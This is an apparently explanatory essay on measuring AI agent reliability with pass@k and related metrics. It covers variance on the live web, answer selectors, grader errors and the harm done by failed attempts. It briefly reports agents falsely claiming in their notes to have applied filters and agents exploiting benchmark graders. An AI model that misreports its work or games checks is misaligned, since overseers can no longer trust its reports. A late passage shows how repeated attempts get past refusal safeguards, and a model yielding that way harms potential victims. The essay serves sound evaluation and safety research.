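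An easier method needs no copies. If two attempts at the same task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that they disagree, with one succeeding and the other failing, is 2p(1 − p). Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the variance p(1 − p). Two attempts run at the same time face nearly the same web, so half their disagreement rate estimates only the agent's part of the variance. In the example of the website that works on 80 percent of days, attempts would disagree 30 percent of the time on the same day and 48 percent of the time on different days. Halving these rates gives 0.15 for the agent and 0.24 for the total, which leaves 0.09 for the web.

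A team that already makes three attempts per task could run two of them at the same time and the third on another day. On the 1,266 BrowseComp questions, the rates of disagreement between simultaneous attempts and between attempts on different days would each have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points or less, which is precise enough to detect a large effect of the web. The method counts some of the web's variation as the agent's, because a search engine may rank results differently for two requests sent in the same second. Sending pairs of identical queries without an agent would show how often that happens.

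### Variation without the live web

Tests in resettable environments also show how much agents vary on their own. For *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) built 106 long office tasks on 23 real business applications, which they installed on their own machines and restored to the same starting state before each attempt. Agents receive partial credit for each part of a task they complete. On a task about an employee's grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68 out of 1 in three attempts. In the best attempt, it finished all the work in the personnel system, recorded two expenses and created three follow-up tasks.

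On another task, about repaying an employee's expenses, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. Shi and colleagues attribute such variation between attempts to early decisions, such as which application to open first or whether to give up on a form. An agent that uses 50 steps on a failing approach may have too few left to finish.

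Shi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that the reset rules out the environment as a cause of the variation. Applications that start in the same state can still respond at different speeds, and a page that loads late can lead the agent to click on something else. The two tasks are also selected examples, so they do not show how common such large swings are. But the environment had no third-party website outages, changing search results or new content, and the same model still ranged from making no progress to completing most of a long task.

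Agents also vary on very short tasks. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks that involve a single web page element, such as a slider, date picker or reorderable list, and take a person about three actions on average. They ran several models twice on a subset of 278 tasks, using the same software and pages each time.

GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, scored 52.5 percent in both runs, but 48 tasks (17.3 percent) had different results. Of these, 24 went from success to failure and 24 from failure to success.

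The model solved 122 tasks in both runs and 170 in at least one, so its pass^2 was 44 percent and its pass@2 was 61 percent. Its average score stayed the same partly by coincidence, since 48 changed results would typically shift it by two or three points. If the model had been equally likely to succeed on every task, about half the results would have changed, but only 48 did. Most of its successes and failures were therefore repeatable, though a second attempt still added almost nine points, none of them due to an unstable web.

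The other models in the repeated test were more consistent. Gemini 3 Flash, with software that also gave it the structure of each page, had the same result on 97.5 percent of tasks. Results changed mostly on medium and hard tasks, and on those involving sliders and dragging, which agents generally do badly.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero and also ran the model so that its rounding didn't depend on the server's other requests. Such an agent should always take the same action when given the same screen. If OSWorld's virtual machines also behaved identically each time, every task would succeed on all three attempts or on none, and pass^3 would equal pass@1.

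| Model | Usual settings: pass@1 | Usual settings: pass^3 | Deterministic: pass@1 | Deterministic: pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 29.0% | 20.5% |

The gap between the two measures barely shrank for OpenCUA and UI-TARS, and it grew for Qwen, so something other than random word choice must still have differed between attempts. Some part of the agent may not have been fully deterministic, or the restored machines may have looked slightly different to it, for example because it took a screenshot just before a window finished opening. If such small differences were the cause, the agents must be very sensitive to them, since a person would hardly notice them.

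It can be unclear whether the agent or the web is responsible for a failure. If a deterministic agent fails because a page loads half a second late, the failure counts toward the web's part of the variance in the formula above, because the agent's own randomness played no part. But a sturdier agent would have waited, and improving the agent might be the easier way to prevent such failures.

Ambiguous instructions are another source of variation. If a request to sort a table does not specify a direction, an agent may sort it in ascending order on one attempt and descending order on the next, and the grader may accept only one. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to state what the grading programs check, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed on all three attempts rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 61.2 to 67.3 percent and Kimi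 2.5 from 35.7 to 38.2 percent. The models and the environment were unchanged, so some of the apparent unreliability came from the wording of the tasks.

### What the live web adds

*PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki et al., 2026) provides some of the few repeated measurements on live websites at temperature zero. Its benchmark has 2,524 requests across 317 websites. Each request depends on the user's browsing history, such as finding a book in the genre the user usually enjoys or the recipe they looked at last Tuesday. The team ran two models three times with each of four ways of using the history. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.4 percentage points, and the team attributes this variation mainly to the live web because the models ran at temperature zero.

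That attribution has the same weakness as WebDancer's. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature zero on 500 tasks that didn't use live websites. PersonaTrail ran Qwen3.6-27B on about 500 to 765 requests per setting, so the agent's own variation could account for the whole spread. The live web may have contributed, but these runs do not show that it did.

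They do give a rough limit on one kind of web problem. A fault that affected many websites or the agent's internet connection for an entire run would have moved that run's average, but the averages stayed close together. Faults on individual websites would mostly have canceled out in the average, like the changed results in ComponentBench. On PersonaTrail's preference tasks with a single website, the best method with Qwen3.6-27B averaged 54.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. By the formula in the previous section, two runs would disagree on about 19 percent of the requests, but this estimate is rough because it comes from only three runs.

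PersonaTrail's analysis of failures shows the web's part more directly. CAPTCHAs and other bot defenses appeared in 3 to 18 percent of failed attempts, depending on the model. For an agent that fails half the time, removing all of them would raise the success rate by at most 1.5 to 9 percentage points. In 62 to 96 percent of failures, the agent had the information it needed about the user but did not reach the right page. The two groups overlap, because a bot check can stop an agent from reaching the page.

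These figures probably understate the trouble an agent would have on unscreened websites. Yang and colleagues tested candidate sites beforehand and kept those that a browser could navigate for a long time without encountering a CAPTCHA or login page. The figures also omit slow pages and poor search results, which may cause failures without an obvious sign.

Before each round of testing, the PersonaTrail team also looks for tasks that have become impossible. A program replays recorded browsing sessions, and the team keeps a task if at least three replays still reach their final pages. If not, a language model that knows the exact target tries to reach it another way. The team repairs or excludes tasks that fail both checks. This removes most cases like the long outage at the start of this section, although a website can still go down after the checks.

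An evaluator could also measure how often the web works during a test by running a replay alongside every attempt by the agent. A replay repeats the same recorded actions each time, so when it fails, the cause is the website or the connection. In the opening example, the replay would fail 30 percent of the time on the unreliable website and never on the one that always works. On real sites, this method would somewhat overstate how many of the agent's failures the web causes, because a recorded click fails when a button moves, whereas an agent can look for the button.

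### Adding faults on purpose

Researchers can also create the faults themselves. WAREX, the testing tool from the first section, adds slow loading, timeouts and failed address lookups to existing benchmarks. Because researchers control when these faults occur, they can attribute a fall in the agent's success rate to them, which is hard to do on the live web.

The effect of page failures depends heavily on how the agent reacts to them. Suppose a task requires 20 pages and each has a 2 percent chance of failing to load. An agent that gives up at the first failed page loses a third of the attempts it would otherwise have completed. If it refreshes the page and recovers nine times out of ten, it loses only 4 percent. A statement such as "the web causes 30 percent of failures" therefore applies only to a particular agent on a particular set of sites.

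Even changes that leave a task possible can cause failures. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues repeated the tests with cosmetic changes to the OSWorld desktops. Each model made one attempt in the original environment and two in altered ones. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all three times fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4 to 41.6 percent, though this change was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's stayed at about 36 percent.

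In the unaltered environment, Claude's pass^3 was 9 points below its pass@1 of 70.2 percent. The cosmetic changes to the desktop widened that gap to almost 12 points. On this evidence, the agent's inconsistency in a fixed environment was the larger problem, and visual changes made it worse. Live websites can change more disruptively than these desktops did, so changes to them may have a larger effect.

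Fault injection cannot measure how often faults occur naturally, so an evaluator has to get that rate from logs or replays. It can also give misleading results if the tool adds each fault independently, because ten timeouts spread over a day affect a pass@k curve differently from one outage that lasts all afternoon.

Developers can also remove faults instead of adding them. Alibaba's team put a software layer between Tongyi DeepResearch and its tools that handles some of the recovery from faults, so temporary faults are a less likely explanation for the rise in the agent's BrowseComp score from one attempt to three. Different searches and different readings of the results are more plausible causes, especially at a temperature of 0.85. The team could check this by running the agent with and without the layer and comparing how often its attempts disagree.

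### When attempts affect one another

The usual formulas for pass@k assume that attempts are independent, and on the live web that assumption often fails. The most obvious reason is a shared outage. If the agent makes all its attempts under the same web conditions, then

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − s)^k

where the average is over the possible states of the web. This is never higher than 1 − (1 − p)^k, the value for independent attempts with the same success rate. The corresponding pass^k, the average of s^k, is never lower than p^k. Shared conditions therefore make an agent look more consistent than it would be over a longer period.

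The table uses the earlier example of a website that works on 80 percent of days and an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of its attempts when the site works.

| Result of three attempts | All on one day | On three separate days |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 79% | 94% |
| Three successes | 34% | 22% |

With more attempts on a single day, pass@k would level off at 80 percent. Ten attempts on the same day are only about as informative for estimating p as 2.3 attempts on separate days.

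An agent's attempts can also change how a website responds. Many sites limit the number of requests from one IP address. Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance of success on each of its first two visits, after which the site blocks it. Its pass@3 is 84 percent, the same as its pass@2, instead of the 94 percent it would reach without the block. Its average success rate over the three attempts is 40 percent, which is lower than the 60 percent a user making one attempt would get. The standard estimator of pass@k cannot correct this, because it treats the third attempt as interchangeable with the first. Running the attempts in parallel does not help if they share an address, since they may reach the limit sooner.

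Cookies, the small files that let a site recognize a returning visitor, can help or hinder later attempts. If the agent accepts a cookie notice in the first attempt, it may not have to do so again in the next. But the shopping basket may still hold the wrong product from the previous attempt, so an agent that does everything right the next time would order two items. A search service may also adjust its results to the user's earlier searches. Starting a new browser profile for each attempt removes the cookies, although the site may still recognize the network address.

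Pass@k can rise too quickly when changes to an account carry over between attempts. Suppose a task requires two settings, and the agent independently gets each one right on half its attempts. With a full reset between attempts, it completes the task 25 percent of the time, and its pass@2 is 44 percent. If the account keeps each correct setting, the probability that both are in place is 56 percent after two attempts, and 77 percent after three instead of 58. Some of those successes combine settings from different attempts, none of which completed the whole task. Pass@k rises too slowly when the first attempt does something that later attempts cannot repeat, such as canceling the only order in the account.

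Agents can also leave traces that other agents find. A question posted on a public forum during one attempt may appear in the search results of the next, perhaps with an answer. The evaluator's own software could also let one attempt affect another. A layer that stores search results, as Alibaba's does, returns the same list whenever an agent repeats a query. If the stored results carry over between attempts, they reduce random differences, but they also repeat any bad list. Making the attempts more alike would normally flatten the pass@k curve.

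Slow changes to websites can make pass@k misleading when evaluators spread their attempts over months. Suppose an agent had a 90 percent chance of completing a task in March, but a redesign reduced it to 30 percent by June. One attempt in each month gives a 93 percent chance of at least one success, while two attempts in June give 51 percent. A pass@2 based on both months would mostly reflect the agent's performance on the old version of the website.

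### Better ways to run and report repeated attempts

An evaluator who wants to know how an agent performs on the current web should therefore spread the attempts over several days, but not so many that the tasks change. Each attempt should start with a new browser profile and, where possible, an account restored to its original state. For tasks that change something on a live site, the evaluator may need a separate account for each attempt or a copy of the site that can be reset.

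The log of each attempt should record timeouts, CAPTCHAs, blocked requests and failed tool calls, whether or not the attempt succeeded. If an evaluator looks for faults only in failed attempts, every fault will seem to have caused a failure. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task shows whether faults made success less likely. Logs of successful attempts also show how often the agent recovered from faults.

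Calculating pass@k only from attempts without faults favors the agent on long tasks. If each page has a 1 percent chance of failing, an attempt that visits 10 pages has about a 10 percent chance of encountering a fault, and one that visits 50 pages has about a 40 percent chance. An agent that wanders around a site therefore has more of its bad attempts discarded than an efficient one does. The agent also causes some faults itself, such as when a site blocks it for sending too many rapid requests. Publishing one score that counts faults as failures and another that excludes them would show readers how much the choice matters.

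Variation within a day and variation between days also need separate figures, because extra runs on the same day reduce only the first. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent are usually enough to detect an improvement of two percentage points when the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. That calculation assumes independent runs. If changes in the web also shift the average by about one point from day to day, nine runs on a single day have a standard error of 1.1 points, and more runs that day cannot bring it below 1. Spreading the nine runs over nine days reduces the standard error to 0.6.

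For individual tasks, the evaluator can publish how often two attempts on the same day had different outcomes, and how often two attempts on different days did. If the two rates are close, a steadier web probably wouldn't make the agent much more consistent, and the developer should work on the agent. If outcomes differ much more often between days, the logs should show whether the web was down or whether the agent failed to handle a small change, such as a button that had moved.

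## When one success among many attempts is useful

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight language model, found the right answer at least once in 32 attempts on 67 percent of a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions. A vote for the most common of the 32 answers was right 40.8 percent of the time. On another 26 percent of the questions, the agent had found the right answer but the vote went to a wrong one.

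The 67 percent comes from a grader, which has the correct answer on file. A user has to rely on a selector, a rule or model that picks one of the attempts without knowing the answer. No selector can score higher than pass@k, because it can only pick a correct attempt if there is one. Picking at random scores pass@1 on average. A selector's usefulness is therefore the share of the gain between these two levels that it recovers:

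share recovered = (accuracy of the selected attempts − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

GLM-4.5 had a pass@1 of 16 percent in this test, so voting recovered about half of the gain. This share can be negative if a selector tends to choose wrong attempts over right ones.

### Voting, judging and comparing

Majority voting submits the most common answer among the attempts, which works well when wrong answers rarely agree. Suppose an agent gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and never repeats a wrong answer. In ten attempts, the right answer appears at least twice, and so wins the vote, 85 percent of the time. If the agent instead gives one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, the right answer usually loses, and more attempts make it less likely to win. With 100 attempts, it wins about 11 percent of the time. Pass@10 is 97 percent in both cases.

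With enough votes, the winner is the agent's most likely answer. Majority voting therefore levels off at the share of questions where that answer is right, while pass@k keeps rising with more attempts on any question the agent sometimes gets right. Voting also requires answers that a program or model can sort into groups, so it works for names and numbers but not for research reports that all differ.

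A model judge reads the record of each attempt and gives it a verdict or a score, and the selector submits the attempt with the best score. Some judges can also run searches or programs to check the record. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two attempts at a time and keeps the better one, so choosing among k attempts takes k − 1 comparisons. Picking the better of two attempts can be easier than giving each one a meaningful score.

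### How much selectors recover

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) ran five models four times each on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. The search tasks came from BrowseComp and WebVoyager. Each model then compared its own attempts in pairs and picked one. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Tasks | Pass@1 | Attempt picked by pairwise comparison | Pass@4 | Share of the gain recovered |
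|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 24.2% | 29.7% | 49% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 64% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 42.7% | 58.7% | 23% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 52.2% | 66.4% | none |

On tool use, which included customer-service tasks like those in τ-bench, the models were no better at picking a successful attempt than random choice, and three were worse. DeepSeek-V3.2's pass@k rose from 60 percent with one attempt to 81 percent with four, but the attempts it picked succeeded only 56 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 53 percent with one attempt to 44 percent for the attempts it picked.

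Majority voting recovered 57 percent of the gain on the search tasks, slightly more than pairwise comparison, and 58 percent on the reasoning tasks, where pairwise comparison did much worse. The paper also reports majority votes for coding and tool use, but those votes rely on the grader's verdicts, which a user would not have.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge the attempts one at a time, and on the search tasks it recognized only about a third of the correct ones. They suggest that a model judges its own work better because the reasoning is familiar. But GPT-5 may simply have been stricter. Their measure counts only how many correct attempts a judge approves, so a judge that approved everything would get a perfect score.

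More attempts do not necessarily help when the judge choosing among them is weak. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-AgentForge*, tested several selectors on a small agent model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. When a model judged the attempts in a knockout tournament, it did fairly well with two candidates but got worse with larger pools, and a larger judge hardly helped. The best selector used no judge and picked the attempt in which the agent's word choices had been most confident, as measured by its own probabilities. With eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, this method solved 45.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 39.4 percent in the model's ordinary test, but still fell clearly short of pass@8.

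Newer selectors come closer to pass@k. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chose among five recorded runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which an agent does by typing commands. At least one run had passed on 86 tasks, but all five had passed on 50 of these, so the choice could affect the result on only the other 36.

On those 36 tasks, a judge that read the transcripts picked a passing run 24 times. Its scores barely distinguished the runs, with 139 of 180 falling between 0.45 and 0.55. Sun and colleagues then used the same model in a system that works out what the task requires before looking at the agent's account of its work, restores the files the agent left behind, and runs checks on them. This system picked a passing run 30 times. Part of that lead may come from the scoring, which counts a tie for first place as correct if any of the tied runs passed.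 Some of it may also be due to chance, since there were only 36 tasks.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Zeng and colleagues quote a BrowseComp question that asks for a video game from 1992. The first game in its series appeared in a famous record book, the third inspired a later sequel, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game could mean looking through hundreds of series. Once someone suggests a title, a few searches can show whether it fits each clue.

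Zeng and colleagues found that GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to answer a BrowseComp question and 18 to check a proposed answer. On GAIA, the figures were 17 and 11. On xbench-DeepSearch, another set of search questions, checking was about as hard as answering, so they did not use a checker there.

The checker is the same kind of agent with different instructions. It receives a question and a proposed answer, searches for evidence on each condition, and returns a confidence score. The selector can submit the answer with the highest score or hold a weighted vote, in which each attempt counts in proportion to its score. With eight attempts per question, an ordinary vote gave GLM-4.5 an accuracy of 35.7 percent. A weighted vote raised this to 45 percent with about 100 extra tool calls per question. Adding 24 more attempts without a checker took about 560 extra calls and raised accuracy only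 to 40.8 percent.

A version with longer searches and repeated checks scored 54 percent with 32 attempts, well below the 67 percent that the ordinary version would have scored with a perfect selector. These figures come from 100 questions, so each has a standard error of almost 5 points.

A model that can find correct answers may still be poor at checking them. Zeng and colleagues found this with Tongyi DeepResearch, so they had GLM-4.5 check its answers. With 16 attempts and a weighted vote, the two models together answered 69 percent of the sampled BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 43 percent for Tongyi DeepResearch in a single attempt.

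How easily a model can check an answer probably explains much of the difference between tasks in the first table. A judge can often see from an error message that a program does not work. A customer-service task is harder to judge because success depends on long policy documents and on the exact final state of a database. If the agent misread the policy, the same model may well misread it again when it acts as the judge. For some math questions, the only way to check an answer is to solve the problem again.

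### Why checking is hardest on the hardest tasks

Even a fairly good checker does badly on tasks that the agent rarely completes. Suppose an operator keeps running an agent and submits the first attempt that the checker accepts. Let r be the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong ones. With no limit on the number of attempts, the probability that the submitted attempt is correct is

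p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

If a checker accepts 90 percent of correct attempts and 10 percent of wrong ones, then 90 percent of accepted attempts are correct on a task where the agent succeeds half the time. That share falls to 32 percent when the agent succeeds 5 percent of the time, and to 8 percent when it succeeds 1 percent of the time. On these harder tasks, wrong attempts outnumber correct ones by so much that most accepted attempts are wrong, and making more attempts does not change the proportion.

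Pass@k approaches 100 percent on all three tasks. At large k, most of its increase comes from tasks where each attempt has a small chance of success (p), which is where an imperfect checker is least useful. The gap between selected accuracy and pass@k therefore tends to widen as k grows. Only a checker that almost never accepts a wrong attempt, such as a thorough set of unit tests, avoids this.

### Merging several attempts into one answer

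An operator can also combine the attempts instead of choosing one. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes one way to do this, called Heavy Mode. Several agents each work on the whole question in parallel. Each agent keeps its notes short by rewriting a running report after every step. Another model then reads all the reports and proposed answers and writes a final answer. It reads the reports because the full transcripts of even two or three agents could be too long for it.

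| Test | Average single attempt | Heavy Mode | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4% | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 46.7% | 58.1% | 63.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.9% | 38.3% | 45.9% |

Heavy Mode's gain was 92 percent of pass@3's on BrowseComp, but only 42 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. This fits the idea that the gap between Heavy Mode and pass@3 depends on how easy the answers are to check, since a few searches are less likely to verify the answer to an expert-level physics question than the answer to a question about a video game.

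The comparison is only approximate. The description of Heavy Mode gives the number of parallel agents only as n. If n is more than three, the fair comparison would be with a higher pass@k. The agents also manage their notes differently in Heavy Mode, which could change how often each one succeeds.

A method that combines reports from several agents can score higher than pass@k. One agent might identify who wrote a publication and another the right year, with neither finding the title. A model that reads both reports could put the two facts together and answer a question that every agent had failed. It could also reject a correct answer because it conflicts with the other reports.

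Of the results above, Heavy Mode's 58.3 percent best indicates what a user of Tongyi DeepResearch could get from several attempts at a BrowseComp question, because the system must give one final answer. Developers who report pass@k could also report the accuracy of a single final answer, along with the number of attempts and the compute used to select it.

### How grading errors add up

Graders make mistakes too, even though they know the answer or can inspect the result. If a grader wrongly accepts a share f of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, an impossible task counts as solved with probability

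1 − (1 − f)^k

If a grader wrongly passes 2 percent of failed attempts (f = 2 percent) and its errors are independent, it has a 33 percent chance of passing at least one of 20 failed attempts (k = 20). Suppose an agent always completes 60 tasks in a hundred and can never complete the other 40. With this grader, its measured pass@1 would be 60.8 percent, close to the true 60 percent. Its pass@20 would be 73 percent, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the agent can sometimes complete some of the other 40 tasks.

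*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often attempts that automatic evaluators accepted as successful had in fact failed. Six experts reviewed 1,302 attempts by four web agents, and the team compared their verdicts with those of 12 model judges and of the benchmarks' own rule-based programs. At least 30 percent of the attempts that each model judge accepted had failed, compared with 16 percent of those that the rule-based programs accepted.

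In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had purchased them. Judges also tended to believe agents that falsely claimed in their notes to have applied a search filter.

The published figures, together with the agents' success rate, imply that the best judge, based on GPT-4o, accepted about 13 percent of failed attempts, and the rules accepted about 4 percent. The table shows how often an impossible task would count as solved at these error rates.

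| Share of failed attempts accepted | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 4% (rule-based programs) | 4% | 18% | 56% |
| 13% (GPT-4o judge) | 13% | 50% | 94% |

Real errors probably add up more slowly than this. A judge that misreads an instruction is likely to misread it on every attempt, which inflates pass@1 as well as pass@k. The judges also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate. Even the experts are not a perfect standard, because two of them disagreed on about 11 percent of the attempts they both reviewed.

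The rule-based programs made the opposite mistake more often, rejecting 44 percent of the attempts that the experts considered successful. One task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence failed because the program accepted only the words "Acadia National Park".

Wrong rejections distort pass@k less than wrong acceptances do, because a later attempt can make up for them. If a program rejected 44 percent of successes at random, an agent that never failed would have a measured pass@5 of 98 percent but a measured pass^5 of only 5 percent. An evaluator should therefore worry most about wrong acceptances when testing whether an agent can ever do a task, and about wrong rejections when testing whether it always does.

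Both kinds of error can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the experts found that GPT-4o completed 42 percent of the tasks and Qwen2.5-VL 33 percent, while their scores under the rules were 26 and 30 percent.

Agents get some wrong solutions accepted by exploiting the grader. Sun and colleagues report that their checking system found solutions that had exploited the benchmark's own grader. Extra attempts give an agent more chances to find such a solution, which pass@k would count as a success.

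The published scores of Operator, a web agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, show how much grading rules can matter. OpenAI reported that Operator completed 87 percent of the WebVoyager tasks. Akkil and colleagues ran it on their revised version of the test, had people judge every attempt, and got 68.6 percent. With 535 tasks, the standard error is about 2 points, so the difference from OpenAI's figure is too large to be due to chance. In their test, Operator's success rate ranged from 35 percent on Booking.com to 100 percent on Apple's website.

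Grading errors cannot explain the whole 18-point gap, because the two tests differed. Akkil and colleagues replaced some easy tasks with harder ones and failed any attempt that found the answer on a different website from the one specified. OpenAI had left out some of the original tasks and did not publish its grading method. Most of Akkil's team works for Emergence AI, which makes a competing web agent. The gap shows how far a score can move when the tasks, rules and graders all change, but not how much of the original 87 percent was wrong.

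Akkil and colleagues also describe a grading procedure that can only raise a score. The developers of another agent, Browser Use, had a program label each attempt as a success, a failure or unknown, then reviewed only the failures and unknowns by hand. This corrects wrong rejections but leaves every wrong acceptance in place, and under pass@k those errors would build up as attempts are added.

### When failed attempts do damage

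Pass@k ignores what happens in the failed attempts. This does no harm on a test that resets after every run, but on a real account an agent might email the wrong customer, delete a file or pay for a hotel room the user does not want. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of such a mistake, five attempts have a 23 percent chance of at least one.

An operator who retries until the agent succeeds makes 1/p attempts on average. If h is the chance of harm per attempt, the expected number of harmful actions per completed task is

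h / p

With h = 5 percent, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time causes about one harmful action for every 18 completed tasks, while an agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time causes one for every four. Both have a high pass@20, but the second would be a poor choice for managing someone's bookings.

The experts in Lù and colleagues' study also noted whether each agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. The published figures imply that they flagged about 72 of 1,106 attempts, or 6.5 percent. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five attempts would be flagged is 29 percent. Not all of these actions would have caused real damage, and the agents are now old, but an assumed rate of 5 percent does not seem extreme for agents of that generation.

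Model judges were unreliable at identifying these actions. The GPT-4o judge caught 92 percent of them, but an operator who relied on it would have to investigate about 12 false alarms for every real problem.

Successful attempts can also do damage if there is more than one. If the task is to order a printer and three of five attempts succeed, the user gets three printers. A selector needs several finished attempts to choose from, and choosing the best one does not cancel the other orders. The operator has to either check each attempt reliably as soon as it finishes and stop after the first success, or keep the attempts from taking effect.

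Programmers routinely make each attempt on a separate copy of the program and put only the chosen version into the real one. Web agents can do something similar when the task has a clear last step. An agent could find a flight and fill in the booking form in each of five attempts, and a person could then approve one of them before the agent pays. This does not work if the important actions come early, such as messaging a supplier whose reply determines the next step.

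### Where pass@k is the right measure

The clearest case is still the original use of pass@k, programming with good unit tests. The tests catch nearly all wrong programs, and the failed ones do no harm when run in a separate copy of the environment. A mathematician can use a proof checker in the same way. If one attempt in a thousand produces a valid proof, the other 999 only use computing time.

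Some web research also meets these conditions. A user who wants the official record of a particular clinical trial can open each page the agent suggests and see within a minute whether it is the right one. Pass@3 is then a fair estimate of how often three attempts will be enough. It is less suitable when the user asks whether any trial of a drug has found a certain side effect, because a "no" is hard to check without repeating the search.

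In these cases, the best choice of k is the number of attempts the user would pay for and check. A pass@100 score means little in practice if an expert needs an hour to check each result.

Pass@k is also the right measure of what a persistent person could get from a model against its developer's wishes. Someone trying to get instructions for a crime can rephrase the request many times and ignore the refusals. A model that complies once in a thousand attempts looks very safe on pass@1, but 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and 3,000 would have a 95 percent chance. In the data that Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed, all 159 harmful requests eventually got past the safeguards of Llama 3 8B.

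For a safety test of this kind, k should reflect how many attempts a determined person could make, which may be far more than the three or ten that developers use to test web agents. A pass@10 of zero would be weak evidence of safety against someone who can automate requests. The test should also use the most effective prompts and settings available, because a real attacker would look for them.

Pass@k can overstate this danger because the developer may notice the repeated attempts and close the account. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, and each failure has a 1 percent chance of getting the account closed. A person with one account then has about a 9 percent chance of succeeding before losing it, and a person with ten accounts has about a 60 percent chance. This limit doesn't apply to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

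The person may also be unable to recognize a success. A thief can tell at once whether a stolen password works, but a novice who gets twenty different sets of instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure may not know which one is correct, and trying them out could be slow, expensive or dangerous. The novice's chance of success therefore depends on choosing the correct set as well as on pass@k. Pass@k alone is a closer estimate for an expert who can spot the correct set.

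## Whether occasional success can be trained into reliable success

A high pass@k can be read as a forecast of what training will do. The argument has three steps:

1. A success within k attempts is a real solution, so the agent is able to do the task.
2. Training can turn what an agent does occasionally into what it does usually.
3. An agent's pass@k today therefore forecasts its pass@1 after further training.

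By this reasoning, training should be able to raise Tongyi DeepResearch's single-attempt score on BrowseComp from 43 percent to about 60 percent, the share of questions it already answers in at least one of three attempts.

### Real solutions and lucky guesses

When a problem has few possible answers, an agent given enough attempts can get it right by chance, without having solved it. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues make this objection in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (not the *Beyond Pass@k* on coding agents mentioned earlier). They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model answered every problem correctly at least once. But a program that picked one of the 30 values at random would already have a pass@100 of 97 percent.

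BrowseComp is better protected against guessing than a mathematics test with small whole numbers as answers, because nobody could guess the title of an obscure publication at random. Web agents can still guess after doing part of the work. An agent that has narrowed the field to three publications and picks one at random has a pass@3 of 70 percent. Training would reward the lucky picks, but the agent would learn no method from them that helps with the next question.

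Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a task only if the agent succeeds on at least a set share of its attempts. They write this share as τ (tau) and call the measure Cover@τ:

Cover@τ = share of tasks with p ≥ τ

Agent A from the earlier sections, which succeeds half the time on every task, has a Cover@0.2 of 100 percent and a Cover@0.8 of zero. Agent B, which always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, scores 50 percent on both.

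Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. For a single task,

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

and averaging over tasks gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

For k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. As k grows, the weight shifts to low thresholds. At k = 3, about half the weight lies below τ = 0.2, and at k = 100, more than 99 percent lies below τ = 0.05. A pass@100 score is therefore almost entirely a count of the tasks that the agent solves at least occasionally.

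The choice of threshold can change which model scores higher. On a type of probability problem not used in training, the original Qwen model overtook its trained versions at large k. It also scored well on Cover@τ at thresholds below 1 percent, but its score dropped sharply at 2.5 percent. Averaged over five types of mathematics problem, the original model reached an 80 percent success rate on 1.1 percent of problems, while the model trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, did so on 12 percent.

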